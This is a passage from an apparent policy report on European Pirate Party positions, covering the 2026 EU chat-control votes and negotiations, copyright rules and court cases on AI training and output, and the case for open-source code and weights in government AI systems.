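Encryption may affect the number of reports more than any of this. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose. NCMEC attributes part of the fall to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped searching messages. If that continues, a law that exempts encrypted messages will cover a shrinking share of messages, which helps explain why the Commission originally wanted to include encrypted ones.

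### The votes and negotiations of 2026

The interim regulation was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission had proposed to extend it for two years. In March, Parliament first rejected the automated assessment of unknown content by a majority of one vote, according to Breyer, whom Tsai (2025) quotes in a later update to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. On 26 March, Parliament then rejected the whole proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

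The exemption therefore lapsed. More than 245 organisations condemned this in ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*, warning that the consequences would be "devastating". The Commission urged both sides to "dramatically speed up" their work on new rules, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). The number of reports over the following three months could be used to test ECLAG's warning, since a sharp fall would show how much police depend on voluntary scanning, but no official count appears to be public yet.

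The governments revived the extension in the summer, and Parliament voted on it again on 9 July. Of those who voted, 314 members were for rejecting it and 276 were not. But rejection at that stage required a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes, so absences in effect counted in the extension's favour. It passed, although its opponents had three more votes than when they won in March. Rudl describes this as a manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and the Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) called the procedure "Byzantine-like". The new interim regulation is valid until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

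In the negotiations over the CSA Regulation, the governments want to drop compulsory detection orders and permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. Parliament wants to keep the orders but direct them at suspects, with a judge's approval. According to Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, said in December 2025 that he preferred Parliament's approach because he was disappointed that the governments had settled for voluntary detection.

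Some defenders of privacy also criticize Parliament's approach. Reuter notes that its orders may themselves endanger private communication. Unlike voluntary scanning, they would compel a provider to search. In the autumn, negotiators had still not settled whether an order could cover only individual users or also groups of users and parts of a service. An order for part of a service would expose people who are not under suspicion to searches, which the Pirates say they want to prevent. The German Bar Association demands tighter limits: concrete suspicion, a judge's order, a named suspect, a search only for known material, and protection for lawyers' communications with their clients.

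At the trilogue of 29 September, negotiators agreed on the EU centre's tasks but not on private messages. Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed "search plans", in which companies would describe their technology and their safeguards against errors. The searches would cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. Rudl reports that even the German government's negotiators did not understand what the plans were supposed to be. The governments feared that searching only individual users would find less material than voluntary scanning does now. The presidency also had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaign site's summary of the presidency's own note on the meeting.

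By November, according to the German cable, the presidency had found compromises with the rapporteur, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but the shadow rapporteurs would not support them. It was therefore considering bringing in the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Gregorová said she was worried about this strategy, which would bypass her and the other shadow rapporteurs. The presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

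A further leak on 1 December showed that the presidency had also proposed dropping the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all. On the same day, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised a new open letter in which nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Reuter wrote that day that a deal at the next trilogue, on 8 December, was far from certain.

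Ireland has reason to hurry, because Lithuania takes over the presidency in January and, according to an unnamed Brussels source cited in *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026), has said it will not put any energy into the subject. The source also claims that governments have discussed abandoning the CSA Regulation if they can make voluntary scanning permanent. If the talks fail, companies may continue scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

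## Copyright, AI training and open-source code

Copyright is the Pirates' oldest subject, and AI raises two questions about it that people often confuse. The first is whether anybody should own what an AI system produces. The second is whether a company may train the system on other people's books, songs and pictures. Someone could think that nobody owns a machine-made song and also that the company should have paid the songwriters whose work it used. The European Pirates have clearly answered only the first question.

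### Works made by AI

In the copyright chapter of its programme *Education, Culture, Research & Free Knowledge*, the European Pirate Party "strictly" opposes "additional layers of copyright restriction for AI-generated outputs", such as texts and paintings. It regards every exclusive right over a work as a monopoly, and believes the state should grant or keep one only if it serves the public interest, always limit it in time, and never extend it retroactively. Copyright is supposed to motivate authors to produce more, but the party believes it mainly enriches a few huge corporations in practice.

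Copyright is usually justified as an incentive for people to create. That justification is especially weak for AI output, because software doesn't require that incentive. A company can also generate millions of pictures cheaply. If each one were copyrighted, the company could own the rights to all of them, and human artists might face claims over resemblances they could not easily explain.

EU law already requires a human author's own creative choices for copyright protection, so the Pirates are largely defending the present rules. Other countries have extended protection further. Ukraine, for example, introduced a special 25-year right in computer-generated works in 2023. Like the Pirates, the European Parliament said in a March 2026 resolution that copyright should not protect content made entirely by AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI,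 says European Parliament*. Works that a person makes with AI's help are harder to judge. An illustrator may spend days rewriting prompts, choosing among results and painting over them, and the programme does not specify how much of that work is needed for protection.

### What the programme implies about training

The chapter does not mention AI training. Its general demands would still affect what developers may do, but the effects described here are inferences, not party policy.

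The party wants the law to protect non-commercial copying, including file sharing. A university or a group of volunteers could then train a model on almost anything, perhaps even on books from pirate libraries. The party also wants a shorter copyright term, which would make older works free for everyone to use, including companies. It does not say how long the term should be, so it is unclear how much of today's training material would become free.

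The party also wants the law to always permit derivative works, meaning works that adapt earlier ones, apart from listed exceptions. This demand could matter more for AI training. It is not limited to non-commercial use, so companies would also benefit if judges treated a model as an adaptation of the works it was trained on. But training begins with copying works unchanged, which the demand does not cover.

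Most large-scale training is commercial, and the programme can support either side of the copyright dispute over it. The party accepts a temporary commercial right and wants creators to be compensated, so a Pirate could consistently demand that OpenAI pay songwriters. Another could cite the rule against extending rights retroactively to oppose any new consent requirement for works already published.

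Felix Reda has taken a much clearer position. He represented the German Pirates in the European Parliament from 2014 and led the resistance there to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, but he left the party in 2019 and does not speak for it. In *GitHub Copilot is not infringing your copyright* (2021), he defended a programming assistant trained on publicly available code against complaints from some free-software developers that it violated their licences. He argued that copyright does not let rightsholders control who reads a work or extracts information from it, and that EU law permits the copying needed for automated analysis. He added that the assistant's output was mostly snippets too short for copyright to protect.

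Reda also made the political argument that people who share their work freely should not call for stricter copyright, because large rightsholders would gain the most from it. This is close to the Pirates' own reasoning about monopolies. Reda wrote the article before he became GitHub's director of developer policy, a job that now gives him a professional interest in the question.

### Permission, consent and payment

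The legal dispute is mainly about the text and data mining exception in the 2019 directive. The directive defines this mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations" (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Anyone, including a company, may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders can opt out, but for works on the internet they must do so in a machine-readable form. They cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies.

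A website operator usually opts out through a small file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. This does little for a photographer whose pictures also appear on other people's sites. Opting out also doesn't remove anything from a model that has already been trained. Lawmakers wrote the exception before chatbots became widespread, and a study commissioned by the European Parliament (2025) found that it doesn't match the way companies now train AI.

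Authors' groups want to reverse the rule so that developers have to ask permission first. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, argues that the constitutional right to property entitles owners of a work to decide whether anyone may use or change it. It therefore wants developers to obtain consent or a licence before training, and also to pay for what their systems produce. Because an author can rarely prove what a company used to train its model, the alliance wants a legal presumption to help authors enforce these rights.

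Rightsholders also fear that companies will use their works to build systems that replace them, as the legal scholar de la Durantaye (2026) explains in *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*. This economic argument is difficult for the Pirates because their old defence of file sharing does not simply carry over to AI training. A company that sells unlimited new songs competes with singers for work, which a teenager who shared a song in 2006 did not do.

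Compulsory consent would require a developer to clear rights in millions or billions of works, which a large company can afford far more easily than a university or a volunteer project. Collective licences might reduce that burden, but they would give more power to collecting societies, which gather fees on behalf of artists. The European Pirates accuse these societies of bullying individuals and small firms.

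On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament largely sided with authors. It voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to call for transparency, fair payment and a way for rightsholders to keep their works out of training, according to its *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. It also wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative system on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* adds that members recommended an extra legal framework for licences. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) criticised the resolution as incoherent, particularly on press publishers. The resolution is not binding, but the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) welcomes it.

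### What the courts have decided

Courts have so far disagreed about AI training. The table compares three cases, using Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the Munich judgment's headnotes in the Bavarian state's legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), and the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the EU's judges decide.

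| | Kneschke v LAION | GEMA v OpenAI | Like Company v Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided or advised | Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Advocate General, November 2026 |
| Copying works to build a dataset | Covered by the exceptions | Covered by the exception | Generally covered |
| Training a model | Not at issue | Not covered | Generally covered |
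| Output that repeats a work | Not at issue | Infringes copyright | May infringe publishers' rights |
| Where the case stands | Before Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Under appeal in Munich | Awaiting the EU court's judgment |

LAION is a non-profit association that compiled a free dataset of nearly six billion pairs of pictures and captions. It downloaded each picture, checked whether the caption matched, and kept only the web address and description, as AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) explains. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one photograph. His picture agency's website had prohibited automated access, but in ordinary prose. The Hamburg judges held that an opt-out is valid only if a machine can interpret it automatically, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI and copyright judicial landscape in Germany* (2026). They also accepted LAION's work as scientific research, which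 even a valid opt-out would not have stopped.

At the Federal Court of Justice in September, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the court to refer the dispute to the EU court. A decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

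The Munich case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT repeated in reply to simple prompts. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, argued that the model still contained the lyrics. OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The judges sided with GEMA, holding that a model contains a copy even if the lyrics exist there only as scattered numerical parameters. They reasoned that mining extracts information about a work, whereas this model had retained the work itself. They held OpenAI responsible for the output because the users had not used elaborate prompts to elicit it.

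The same court went further on 31 July 2026, when it prohibited the music generator Suno from copying certain works or training on them without consent, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. The case involved six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno admitted using at least "Forever Young" during development. That judgment is not final either.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar takes the opposite view of training. The Hungarian news site operator Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles. He still concludes that the mining exception generally permits training. Developers need lawful access, however, which rules out pirate sites and shadow libraries, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EuGH-Gutachten*. That condition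 is stricter than the Pirates' demand for free non-commercial file sharing.

Szpunar is less lenient about Gemini's answers. The chatbot can fetch a news article while a user waits and build a reply from it. In his view, it may repeat the facts, since nobody owns them. But Google may infringe the publisher's rights if the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording and leaves the user with no need to read the original, or if Gemini got past a paywall. Reda fought against the right at stake in 2019. Szpunar's narrow reading would protect the free flow of information, which concerned the right's opponents, but would still hold Google liable for close copies.

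Reda's view of training has therefore gained an influential supporter in Szpunar, though Szpunar warns that some of his opinions on the hypothetical questions are provisional. Reda's argument about output looks weaker now, because whole song lyrics are much longer than the snippets he was defending. If the EU court adopted Szpunar's view, the Munich judges' position on training would be hard to maintain, but OpenAI could still be liable for repeating lyrics. However, Szpunar advises the court not to answer the training questions in this case. If it follows his advice, the LAION case might be the next opportunity to settle them.

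### Open code and the state's AI

Pirates want free access to software as well as culture, and with AI they have applied this demand mainly to governments. Pirate Parties International submitted a written statement to the 24th session of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration, which met in 2025. The organization supports using AI to improve public services but fears that "corrupt governments" will use personal data to restrict people's rights. It recommends open-source algorithms and international rules to protect people from decisions they cannot examine. It also says that countries recovering from war may especially need transparent systems to rebuild trust.

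The association also expects automation to eliminate many jobs and wants the public sector to create new occupations at fair wages. It warns that monopolies could otherwise work with authoritarian regimes and deepen inequality. The statement does not explain how governments would pay for these jobs. It calls for UN treaties on digital rights but does not specify what a government would have to publish about its AI.

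That omission matters because code reveals less about a trained model than about ordinary software. When programmers write the rules for software that assesses benefits claims, an expert can read the code to find out why it rejected an application. A trained model's code mostly describes its structure and how it learns. Its decisions depend on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so two offices running identical code with different weights could treat the same applicant differently.

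The code may still show an outsider that a fraud-detection system takes nationality as an input, but it can't show whether the model has learned to treat a postcode as a substitute for nationality. With the weights, a researcher can test for this by running the model on pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their address and comparing the results. But the weights are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why the model reached a result just by reading them.

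The training data would help explain where a bias came from, but for a government system it may consist of real people's tax or welfare records, which a party devoted to privacy is unlikely to want published. Independent auditors could inspect these records confidentially, while the public received the code, the weights and the test results. The weights might need checking before release, since models sometimes memorise personal details. An auditor would also need to confirm that the office uses the version it has published.

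Open software also makes it easier to change suppliers. The European Pirates oppose "vendor lock-in", in which a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. An office that has a model's code and weights can move it to another data centre or hire a different company to maintain it, while one that rents a closed model over the internet depends on the supplier's prices and updates. Running a large open model still takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, so a free licence alone does not make an office independent.

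The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of its rules unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have to disclose that people are dealing with AI. Developers of general-purpose models can skip some technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use under a free licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Exempt developers must still respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training material, though not the material itself.

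These rules partly suit the Pirates, who want the law to promote and protect free software. But the Act does not require public offices to choose open models or publish their code, so the demand from Pirate Parties International goes further. When Pirate members voted against the Act in 2024, their main public objections concerned surveillance.

The Pirates' aims of weaker copyright and more open code can also conflict. Many free-software licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its source code, and copyright makes that condition enforceable. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, raised this problem in *How the Swedish Pirate Party Platform Backfires on Free Software* (2009). Under the five-year copyright term the Swedish party then proposed, companies could put free code into closed products once the term ended, while keeping their own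 source code secret. Stallman suggested making companies deposit their source code for release when the copyright expired. The European chapter calls for shorter terms without such a safeguard. The same problem would affect AI models released under licences that require sharing.
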